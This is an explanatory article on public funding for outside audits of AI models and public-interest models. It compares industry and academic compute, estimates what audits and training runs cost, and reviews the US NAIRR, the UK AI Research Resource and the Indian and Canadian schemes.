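# Public Funding for AI Audits and Public-Interest Models in Universities and Government

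## Why industry leads AI research, and what the proposals ask for

Under proposals for public funding of AI audits and public-interest models, governments would pay for the computing power, staff, data and testing capacity that people outside AI companies need to examine the companies' models or build their own. Companies make almost all of the leading systems today. Most of the proposals date from 2020 or later. They come largely from universities, though OpenAI employees helped write one of the earliest.

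The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An audit is a structured check of a model, or of its developer, against stated criteria by someone independent of the developer. Monitoring is repeated observation of models over time. How much an outsider can examine depends on what the company releases. Some companies only sell access to a model. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) anyone can download, though the training data may stay secret. A fully open model includes its weights, training data, code and training records, so an outsider could in principle repeat the work.

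Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson set out a short rationale for the proposals in the journal *Science* in 2023. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, an announcement from MIT IDE, the institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where Ahmed and Thompson worked, highlighted their worry that "public interest alternatives for important AI tools may become increasingly scarce". Their request is fairly modest. They ask that universities keep enough capability to audit or monitor companies' models, or to produce alternative models with the public interest in mind, but not that universities do any particular share of AI research.

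The argument for public funding has several steps. Companies have more data, specialists and computing power (compute), so they lead in papers, large models and scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. In AI, whoever leads the applied work also steers the basic research. So if only companies can afford the leading work, nobody with a different motive can check it or offer an alternative. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

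### What companies have more of

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson give the least evidence for industry's advantage in data. Their example is WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. This is an odd choice because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner cannot train a model on their text. The general point, that a company with many users collects data simply by operating, still holds.

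The staffing figures are stronger. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a longer restatement of the case by the same team, takes them from the Computing Research Association's data on universities. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. Life-science companies hired 30% to 40% of PhD graduates in their field over the same period. Companies' hiring of AI faculty from US computer science departments also rose eightfold from 2006, far faster than the number of research faculty grew.

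The share of new AI PhDs who take jobs in industry, which rose until 2020, may now be falling. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the extra graduates took jobs in academia. As an illustration, if companies had been hiring 70 of every 100 graduates and all 22 extra graduates went to universities, the companies' share would fall to about 57%, which would still be a majority.

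The *Science* paper used a model's parameter count as a proxy for compute, because parameter count is one of the main factors in how much compute a model needs and research on scaling had found a strong relation between the two. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times as large as the average academic one. Data from Canada's national research-computing platform show the shortage more directly. Academic demand there for GPUs, the chips most AI work runs on, has grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform has met only 20% of it.

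*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the hardware reported in papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. Teams with industry members reported equipment five times as powerful as that of teams without. The 29-fold gap describes entrants on a single benchmark, so the fivefold gap among ordinary conference papers is probably a better guide to what a typical university group lacks. However, about 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-supplied academic team.

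Besiroglu and colleagues give several reasons for the gap besides price. Large clusters need engineers who know distributed computing, and PhD students working alone or in small teams do not have them. Several leading industry laboratories belong to companies that run cloud data centres. Academics also choose to work on a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute.

Industry leads mostly because it has more money. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about what Google's parent company spent on one laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also compare public budgets with the more than $340 billion that industry spent on AI worldwide in 2021. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets only the US civilian agencies and the European Commission, which planned to spend about $1.2 billion that year, against every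 company in the world, and because corporate spending on AI covers much besides research.

### What companies produce more of

The best-known figures in the *Science* article measure output. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020. On the benchmark for sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text), academia led 77% of the time until 2017 and has not led alone since 2020. The share of presentations at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

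The argument linking inputs to outputs is weakened by the paper's use of parameter count to measure both compute, an input, and capability, an output. A finding that companies train bigger models therefore counts as evidence of both. The paper acknowledges this and defends it on the grounds that compute predicts performance well. Benchmark scores do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that companies pulled ahead.

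Besiroglu and colleagues estimated training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. From about 650 notable models, they selected those in the top quarter for compute among their contemporaries. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams made around 81% in 2022. They excluded models that had entered the dataset only because many people used them, since that criterion favours companies with customers. Among models that learn from unlabelled data, as language models do, the largest from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. The team trained it on supercomputers from a US national laboratory and still used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model.

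Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, extends the count to 2025. Of the 95 notable models released that year, companies made 87, or 91.6%. Companies and universities jointly made five, universities alone made one, and other bodies made the remaining two.

These three counts agree, but they are not independent. Thompson co-wrote both the *Science* article and the compute-divide study, and all three counts draw on the same hand-curated database, which the research institute Epoch AI now maintains. Its curators choose models for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or high citation rates, so a modest university model for a local crop disease would seldom be included. Stanford HAI warns that the database is not a census. Industry's nine-to-one lead would probably hold under any reasonable criteria, but the 91.6% figure is not precise to a decimal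 place.

The claim about papers is now the most outdated. Stanford HAI finds that academia wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%. The 38% in *Science* is higher partly because it counts any paper with at least one industry co-author and covers only leading conferences. It is harder to explain away the fall in industry's influential papers, from 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 to six of those of 2024, though recent lists can still change as citations accumulate.

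A plausible explanation for the fall in industry papers is that companies now publish less of their best work. Other figures in the same chapter fit this explanation. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. If the explanation is right, the fall in papers makes outside scrutiny harder. Nobody could repeat the 29-fold comparison on today's frontier models either, because the parameter counts are missing.

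Size has become a poorer guide to a model's ability. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, yet Stanford HAI describes its results as comparable on several benchmarks. That description is generous in at least one case. A chart in the web edition of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) shows OLMo 3 in last place on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, with 78.1%, while the best model has 95.7%. Still, that gap is much smaller than a 90-fold difference in size would suggest, which matters to anyone deciding whether to attempt a publicly funded model.

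### Why universities cannot simply take the basic research

Industry's lead would matter less if universities could do the basic science and leave the products to companies, which is roughly how drug research works. Eastwood's *Study*, a news article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports Thompson's explanation of why AI research can't be divided between universities and companies in this way. A university can look for a new drug target at reasonable cost, and a company can then pay for the clinical trials. But anyone who wants to add an ability to ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which OpenAI owns and which would cost too much for a university to reproduce.

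Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson borrow the term "Pasteur's quadrant" from Donald Stokes, a scholar of science policy, for research that is both basic and applied, as Louis Pasteur's was. Their example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, which researchers at Google Brain developed in 2017. It was an important step in basic research, and companies put it into their models almost immediately. The people who can afford to work on the applied models therefore do much of the basic research too, and they choose its questions. Ahmed told Eastwood that when industry's benchmarks win, postdoctoral researchers tend to follow industry's lead. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also cite Joel Klinger and colleagues, who found that private-sector researchers specialise in deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, at the expense of other methods, AI ethics and uses in fields such as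 health.

Universities also benefit from industry research. Google published the transformer, and university researchers have used it ever since. Companies gave academics PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software in which many of them write their models, as the *Science* paper acknowledges. To some extent, companies now train models and universities study them. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers investigating it or running experiments on it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference. This arrangement depends on companies continuing to release models worth studying.

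### Auditing and building

Companies have reasons to test their own products, and they see how those products behave among real users, which universities seldom can. Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Customers understand the risks of AI poorly, so a safer product earns little extra. Regulators also struggle to understand the risks, which makes rules hard to write and enforce. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on everyone and do not particularly affect the company. A company that gets to market first may also gain more than one that stops to test.

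Academics are independent of all this, and they tend to publish what they find. Besiroglu and colleagues tested the second point on 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. All-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and the study's regression implies a rate about 32 percentage points lower for all-industry teams. The sample is small, and the result only just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.035). To show the value of independence, they cite a 2021 critique of large language models, after which Google reportedly dismissed one of its authors.

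There are therefore reasons to want well-resourced researchers outside industry. The *Science* paper describes two roles for them, auditing companies' systems and building models, and the costs are very different. An auditor needs access to the company's system, people who know how to test it, and enough compute to run the tests. Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, needed nothing like a company's budget to document racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition in 2018. A builder needs training data, engineers and compute for the training run itself, all of which companies already have more of.

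Thompson partly connects the two. He told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to create a different model to compare it with, and "under those circumstances, you need resources". The *Science* article gives a reason why a small comparison model may not be enough. Some useful abilities seem to appear only in models above a certain size, and some faults, such as toxic language and stereotyping, seem to grow with size. A researcher who can train only small models could therefore miss the behaviour that matters. This is a good argument against relying on small substitutes, but a weaker one for giving auditors the means to train at frontier scale, because an auditor with access to the company's own model doesn't need a substitute.

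That leaves open how much capability is enough. The statistics are less helpful here than they seem, because they measure industry's share of models, papers and benchmark records, and the authors say outright that academia's share is not the goal. Public auditors could be excellent or absent whether companies made 92% of notable models or 60%. A count of outside researchers able to run a serious test on a current frontier model would be more relevant to the proposal, but none of these works includes one.

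### Earlier versions of the proposal

The idea of paying for compute so that outsiders can check on companies is older than the *Science* article. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by nearly sixty people including Besiroglu and several OpenAI staff, urged developers to make verifiable claims about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. Two of its ten recommendations bear on public funding. The first called for a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The last called for government funding bodies to "substantially increase" funding of compute for academics, so that they could verify industry's claims.

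Brundage and colleagues listed four uses for the compute:

- building open-source alternatives to commercial models;
- running copies of companies' models locally, which could expose faults that remote testing misses;
- using AI to test AI, through automated searches for failures and hidden biases;
- repeating training runs, to check what developers say about the compute they used.

They noted that training a model takes more compute than running it, so it is not clear that a verifier always needs resources equal to the developer's, although a verifier may have to run a model many times. They assumed that more compute would help, which they called a conservative assumption, and acknowledged that this might not hold in every case. They also asked governments to weigh the benefit against other uses of the money. In their view, free computing credits from companies could not replace public funding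 in the long term, because such programmes depend on the companies' finances.

A year later, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) set out a Stanford blueprint for a national research cloud that would give academics compute and government data. The emphasis had moved, and its main reasons were the health of basic research and American leadership in AI. Stanford had promoted the idea with 21 other universities since 2020, and it became the NAIRR, the US programme that provides researchers with compute, data and models. The blueprint cited OpenAI's list of 15 well-known, compute-heavy advances between 2012 and 2018. Companies produced 11 of them, including all eight from 2015 onwards. It also compared the estimated cost of training DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo Zero, more than $25 million, with the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's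 whole Robotics Institute.

Ho and colleagues expected that, as a by-product, the cloud would make it easier to audit large models for bias and privacy violations, but they said this would not amount to a regulatory requirement. The cloud also would not break up the concentration of power in the technology industry. They considered several objections, including that the cloud would use a great deal of energy and that it could strengthen the largest technology companies, since the government might have to buy the computing from them. To address the second, they proposed starting with commercial cloud services while testing publicly owned machines. They also disclosed that Stanford had lobbied Congress for the act that set up the planning task force, which is relevant when weighing universities' arguments that they need more compute.

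A programme designed around basic research and national leadership need not produce any audits. It may well spend its whole budget on other worthwhile research, such as protein folding and crop yields. Besiroglu and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended in 2024 that governments steer public compute towards work that companies are likely to neglect: scrutiny and interpretation of large models, safety and security research, open models for problems with little commercial return, and risky exploratory research. They also proposed third-party auditors to provide the scrutiny that academics still could not.

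## Computing power: what audits and training need, and what public programmes supply

Arguments for public compute often group auditors with model builders, although their needs differ greatly. It helps to estimate how much computing each would use.

### What an audit costs

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 replies, and a tester wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the replies are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* replies is 0.9999 to the power *n*. That falls to 5% when *n* reaches 29,956, so the tester needs about 30,000 replies. Statisticians approximate this number with the "rule of three", which divides three by the failure rate.

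Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than an English word. At 2,000 tokens a reply, the test uses 60 million tokens and costs $1,200 at $20 per million. Twenty dollars is a middling price for text written by a large commercial model, and developers charge less for the text a user sends in. Reply length matters more than price, because many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for that too. At 20,000 tokens a reply, the same test would cost $12,000, which an ordinary research grant could still cover.

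The tester would expect about three failures among 30,000 replies, which is enough to show that the failure exists but too few to estimate how often it happens. Estimating the rate to within about 20% either way takes around 100 failures, which would require a million replies and cost $40,000. The calculation assumes that the tester's questions resemble the ones that cause the failure. If the failure appears only after an odd sequence of requests that the tester never tries, buying more replies won't reveal it.

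Somebody then has to find three bad replies among 30,000. Reading them at a minute each takes 500 hours, about three months of one person's work, and costs far more than $1,200. Testers therefore often have a second model mark the replies. If that model wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, a person has to check 300 false alarms along with the three real failures. If it also misses half of the real failures, the tester needs twice as many replies to catch the same number. With or without a second model, skilled time probably makes up most of the cost.

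Tests cost more for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Epoch AI's test on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős allowed up to $300 a problem, or $20,400 for each model. That test measured mathematical ability, but an audit of what an agent does over several hours would have a similar cost structure. At that limit, comparing five models would cost about $100,000. Testers also need to run each task several times, because agents behave differently from one run to the next, and this would multiply the cost.

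An auditor who wants to run an open-weight model privately, or examine its internal activity, needs chips. Memory is often the limit. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, and an H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI data centres use, holds less than 100. Two chips are enough for that model, but one with a trillion parameters needs more than twenty. The computation is modest. Generating 60 million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model would take about six chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) at the efficiency typical of training, and perhaps sixty at the lower efficiency typical of generating text.

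Some audits need more compute than testing a model but less than training one. Researchers who want to translate a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand usually train a large set of small additional networks on that activity. When Google DeepMind built such a set for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, it took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version. At the same ratio, a set for the 70-billion-parameter model would take several hundred thousand chip-hours. Public compute makes the most difference for this kind of audit, because most university groups can't afford it, but it is still far cheaper than building a competing model.

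### What training costs

A common estimate of the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, computing the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

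By the rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 4 × 10^14 is a more realistic speed. At that speed, the run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours and would cost $9 million to $13 million at an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

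Meta's Llama 3 70B is the same size and was trained on about as much text, so it provides a check on the estimate. Meta reported 6.4 million chip-hours for it, which implies a speed of about 2.7 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. The assumed speed is therefore about 50% too high, but the estimate is of the right order of magnitude.

Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, the UK's fastest public supercomputer, is a convenient yardstick. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a government call for applicants, lists it as having 5,444 H100 chips, which would provide 47.7 million chip-hours a year running continuously. The table below uses the optimistic speed. Its last column shows a machine twenty times as large, because the UK government plans to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030.

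| Training run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Isambard-AI alone | Twenty times Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 58,000 | 11 hours | half an hour |
| 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | 800,000 | 6 days | 7 hours |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | 33 days | 40 hours |
| Grok-3 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 320 million | 6.7 years | 4 months |

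Grok-3 is a frontier model that xAI released in early 2025. The 6.7 years Isambard-AI would need to train it relies on an outside estimate, so it could be wrong by a good margin without changing the conclusion. Nobody would run one job for that long, because the machine's chips would be obsolete before it finished. In a newspaper column, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, Olson (2026) reports that Anthropic can use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at one data centre in Tennessee. Those chips, forty times as many as Isambard-AI has, could do the Grok-3 run in about two months.

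The table also shows that much useful work needs far less computing power than frontier models do. The smallest run would take about ten months on a university group's eight chips and less than a day on Isambard-AI. The 70-billion-parameter run would take 62 years on the same eight chips. Whether a university can do runs of these middle sizes at all depends on access to a national machine.

Each of these figures covers one successful final run. It leaves out failed runs, smaller trial runs, data preparation and the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. A month-long run on Isambard-AI would also prevent anyone else from using the machine during that time.

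### The American plan and its smaller successor

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to set up a task force with the White House science office to plan a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force had four members each from government, universities and private organisations. Its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

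Most of that, $2.25 billion, would have paid for computing, data, software and training. The money would have come in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years, and each round's equipment would have lasted six years. This schedule was sensible because AI hardware ages quickly. An independent operator would have received $55 million to $65 million a year to run the system, and an outside evaluator $5 million a year to check whether it was working.

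At Isambard-AI's total cost of about $55,000 per chip, including the building, $2.25 billion would buy roughly 41,000 chips. Training Grok-3 would occupy all of them for about eleven months. The task force wanted NAIRR to support resource-intensive training as well as large numbers of users. Its full budget would have paid for many models of the middle sizes in the table, but it would not have put universities at the frontier.

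The task force also designed a system for sharing out the compute, in which researchers would receive credits to spend on computer time, data access or other services. Federal agencies would hand out some credits, up to a cap, often along with their own research grants. The operator would award the rest after judging applications itself. Someone who wanted about $1,000 worth of time, enough for a class for a semester, would fill in a simple form and hear back within two weeks. Panels of expert reviewers would meet every quarter to consider larger projects. Users could also buy extra time, and the operator's leadership would keep 5% to 10% of the total for urgent needs, as research computing centres did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

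Academic researchers would have had priority, and larger companies could have used the system only in small amounts and for research in the public interest. The $1,000 tier is close to the cost of the 30,000-reply test above, so a graduate student could have tested an open-weight model for a rare failure without waiting for a panel. Testing a company's closed model would also have required access to the model.

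NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 that depended heavily on donations. According to NSF's list of contributions, Nvidia gave $30 million, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits. The contributions with a dollar value total about $57 million, less than a tenth of the $750 million that the task force wanted for the first two years alone. The donors presumably set those values themselves. Other contributions are harder to price. One donor gave a million chip-hours, for example, which is less than a quarter of what the 70-billion run needs. Federal agencies added time on their own supercomputers.

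The number of users has still grown quickly. The pilot had connected over 400 research teams and educators to its resources after 18 months, and by September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 research projects. At $3 per chip-hour, the $44 million of computing from Nvidia and Microsoft would provide about 15 million chip-hours, enough for three training runs of the 70-billion-parameter model. Divided among hundreds of projects, that would support many modest studies but very little large-scale training.

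The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The press release did not include a budget, but in its earlier call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF expected to make one award "at up to $35,000,000 for a period of up to 5 years". Over five years that is an average of at most $7 million a year, about an eighth of the task force's lower estimate of what an operator would need.

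The centre will run the web portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data, train users and take over functions from the pilot. NSF barred it from doing its own research, buying or running the machines that researchers use, or holding the competitions that choose new resources. The award includes none of the $2.25 billion that the task force proposed for resources. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years, and any renewal depends on available funds.

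Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas centre, both sat on the task force. The overlap is unsurprising, because few American institutions have operated research computers on this scale. But the people who designed the NAIRR had an interest in getting it built, as Stanford did when it lobbied for the task force.

The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in July 2023, could make the NAIRR more secure by writing it into law. Committees in both chambers of Congress approved versions in 2024, but neither became law, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the House bill in March 2025. The act would authorise the NAIRR but not fund it, so Congress would still have to provide the money through its annual spending bills. NSF went ahead with the operations centre on the recommendation of the White House's AI Action Plan of July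 2025, which a later administration could drop more easily than a statute.

NSF's research funding has also been unsteady. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that from April 2025 NSF terminated many existing grants after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. Some of those grants funded work on detecting deepfakes, which is close to the kind of research the proposals want public money to protect.

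### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK took the more direct route of buying machines. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller supercomputer at the University of Cambridge. Researchers, public bodies and small companies can use both free of charge. Accounts of the first phase's cost range from £250 million to £300 million, including £225 million for Isambard-AI.

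If Isambard-AI runs for five years at 90% of capacity, its purchase cost is about £1.05 ($1.40) per chip-hour. That excludes electricity and staff, so it isn't directly comparable with commercial rents of $2 to $3, but it suggests that public ownership need not be an expensive way to supply compute if the machine stays busy.

Olson visited Isambard-AI in late 2026 and reported that it ran at over 90% of capacity and that applicants for some projects had asked for ten times as much computing time as was available. About three quarters of the time goes to academic research and about a quarter to companies, most of them small or medium-sized. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding agency, decides who gets access. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that the assessors rank applications by quality and check them against government priorities. Access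 comes in rounds, and *AI Research Resource* (2026), the government's page, shows that a general call for AI projects closed on 17 July 2026.

The government commissioned the consultancy London Economics to evaluate the AIRR and published the evaluation in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the evaluators considered the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. They counted 414 projects from 43 universities. Around two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services.

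These results are encouraging, but they come largely from a survey of people who had received free computing power and might want more. The same caution applies to a separate survey in May 2026, in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work they could not otherwise have done. This is believable, given what eight chips can do, but a stronger test would compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out.

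The frequently quoted return of £6 for every £1 of public money comes from a companion report to this evaluation, where it is the central estimate for the UK's AI compute investments as a whole. It is not a measured return on Isambard-AI or Dawn, both of which are too new for most of their economic effects to have appeared.

The evaluators found that capacity had met demand during the period they studied, but that demand was beginning to look constrained by the time they finished. Much of the new pressure comes from start-ups, through the government's Sovereign AI fund, which invests in companies and gives them compute. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion article by an employee of the compute supplier io.net, says that the fund received more than 200 applications in three months, asking for over 67 million chip-hours. That is 1.4 times what Isambard-AI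 could deliver in a year if it did nothing else. Applicants for free compute have reason to ask for more than they need, so the true need is probably lower, but even a third of the hours requested would take up nearly half of the machine's capacity for a year.

To deal with this, the government has committed £1 billion to increase capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). In an April 2026 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister put total spending on public compute at up to £2 billion until 2030, including a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. If capacity does rise twentyfold, measured by chip speed, the UK could in principle use all of it to train a model like Grok-3 in about four months, though by 2030 such a model would be five years behind the frontier.

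New supercomputers fall behind quickly. In the year from November 2025, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th most powerful in the world, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A one-off purchase needs a plan for replacing the machine, which the American task force's two-year cycle would have provided.

Forecasts of demand are a poor guide to how much to build. The consultancy Technopolis, in another report for the government, put current UK demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and predicted 1.1 trillion by 2031. Salmon also reports Technopolis's estimate that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand. The two estimates are inconsistent, because 15% of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, more than a hundred times the annual output of the UK's one Isambard. The 15% may be a share of the users who answered the survey, which would be a much more modest claim.

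### How much goes to audits and safety research

The task force named AI auditing, testing and evaluation among the areas that the NAIRR could help. "Advance trustworthy AI" was one of the NAIRR's four goals, and NSF has kept a version that now mentions interpretability, security and trust. Sayash Kapoor, Mihir Kshirsagar and Arvind Narayanan had made a more specific request in their response to the government's consultation, *National AI Research Infrastructure Needs to Support Independent Evaluation of Performance Claims*. They urged the government to support independent tests of whether AI products work as their makers say, because companies were selling products that could not work as claimed.

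How much public compute has gone to audits or safety research is unknown for both the United States and Britain. NSF gives totals for projects, students and states, and Salmon's account of the British evaluation gives projects and universities, but neither shows how many projects were audits or safety research. Olson's examples from Isambard-AI are a personalised cancer vaccine, a blood test for Alzheimer's disease, and a language model for banks and other regulated industries, which are good uses of a public machine but don't involve scrutiny of frontier models.

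Some compute does appear to go to scrutinising AI. When British ministers announced the AIRR machines in November 2023, they promised priority access to the government's new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests frontier models. In the American pilot, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the social effects of AI. The full amount would pay for more than 800 of the 30,000-reply tests, or about 50 agent tests on the scale of Epoch AI's.

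The OpenAI gift also shows a weakness of building a national resource from donations, because the donor chooses the purpose. Anthropic gave ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model. Nothing is wrong with that choice, but a public body deciding how to use the same access might have asked them to test Claude.

Reserving one per cent of the resources in the task force's plan for audits would cost about $3.75 million a year, enough for around 180 agent tests at $20,400 each or about 3,000 of the simpler tests. Few universities would have the staff to run that many, so a lack of compute does not explain why so few outside audits exist. A programme that bought fewer chips and paid more testers would probably produce more audits.

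Both governments could also ask applicants whether their project examines an existing commercial model and publish the total each year, which would cost almost nothing. The outside evaluator that the task force planned, with its own budget, would have been well suited to do this.

### Ways of supplying compute, and two other countries

Governments can provide compute in several ways, and they carry different risks. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on data and AI, interviewed more than twenty policymakers and experts and sorted public compute into four families:

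- general-purpose machines that governments own, such as the US Department of Energy's supercomputers, which serve many sciences but can spread investment thinly;
- machines or services built for AI, such as the AIRR, which suit AI research (including safety research) but are large projects that are hard to coordinate and specify;
- networks of smaller data centres, such as India's Open Cloud Compute, which could open up the market but which no country has yet tried at very large scale;
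- vouchers or subsidies for commercial compute, as in India's national AI programme, which are quick to set up but may simply enrich existing suppliers.

Davies and Vipra put the NAIRR in the second family alongside the AIRR. That classification fits the task force's plan better than the existing programme. The pilot relied heavily on credits and services from companies, and NSF has told the new operations centre not to run the main hardware. In practice, the NAIRR combines the second and fourth families, with donated credits instead of subsidised ones.

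India relies mainly on the voucher model. Under its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, private data-centre companies offer chips at agreed prices and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for start-ups, researchers and other eligible users. This gave India access to tens of thousands of chips without waiting for a data centre to be built, but the state owns nothing afterwards and pays a market price that changes. TechRadar's contributor reports that rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months of 2026, which would cut the hours a fixed budget buys by about a third. He has an interest in the subject, since his employer rents out chips, but a rise of that size would be a serious problem for any voucher scheme.

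Canada's strategy of December 2024 divided C$2 billion among public supercomputers (up to C$1 billion), incentives for private companies to build data centres (up to C$700 million), and help for smaller companies to pay for compute (up to C$300 million). This hedges against any one approach failing, but leaves each part fairly small. The national research platform meets only about a fifth of academic demand, so even a fivefold increase in academic capacity would only meet existing demand.

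The choice of programme family matters less for audits than these comparisons might suggest. A tester with $1,200 of credits can manage with vouchers and would lose a lot of time waiting for a quarterly panel. A group that trains large sets of interpretability networks, or a 32-billion-parameter model, needs many linked chips for days at a time, so a machine that the state owns and can reserve suits it better.

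### Does public compute subsidise the largest companies?

In October 2021, while the NAIRR task force was still taking evidence, the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, and the research organisation Data & Society objected to the NAIRR. Their main objection, which Ho and colleagues also considered, was that a government renting from the dominant cloud firms would subsidise the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. They also argued that researchers would come to depend on those firms' platforms, and that more compute would encourage the large-scale AI research in which the firms already led, when public money could have funded work that challenged their power.

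Defending the idea against critics, Ho and colleagues wanted to test publicly owned machines alongside commercial services. The task force instead proposed that federal agencies choose several competing suppliers in rounds, with an independent operator recommending which to add or drop and no supplier running the whole system. But one of the twelve people who agreed on this was Andrew Moore, then the head of AI at Google Cloud, so critics had some reason to doubt the task force's neutrality on the question.

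The sums also weaken the charge, at least in its simplest form. The task force's plan would have spent about $375 million a year on resources, roughly a thousandth of what companies worldwide spent on AI in 2021. No large company's position depends on income of that size. In the pilot, the companies donated their services.

The sums do not settle the part of the charge about dependence. A donor whose credits run out next year can influence what researchers choose to study this year, and students who learn on one company's tools tend to keep using them. Public ownership of the machines reduces this problem but does not remove it. Isambard-AI is publicly owned, so no supplier can withdraw it, but it runs on about 5,500 Nvidia chips, and any replacement will probably need Nvidia's chips too. Davies and Vipra, who share some of AI Now's concern, also find the problem in two of their other families,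 because networks of smaller data centres do not address the design and manufacture of chips, and vouchers do not reduce dependence elsewhere in the supply chain.

They recommend that governments keep industry lobbying out of compute strategy, use their purchases as part of a wider industrial policy, consider attaching conditions to users' access and act separately against market concentration. Such conditions on access could directly support audits. A government that gives a company free time on a public machine could require it to let outside researchers test the model it trains there. The quarter of Isambard-AI's time that goes to companies would be an obvious place to start, although those companies are small and their models are not the ones that most worry the proposals' supporters.

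Governments have less to bargain with when dealing with the largest companies, because those companies have far more compute than any public programme could offer them. An auditor who tests their models through the ordinary commercial service also pays them, at about $1,200 for the simple test described above. This subsidy is trivial, but it is a bigger problem that the company can set the terms of the service and close the auditor's account.

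## Keeping researchers in public service, and the influence of industry money

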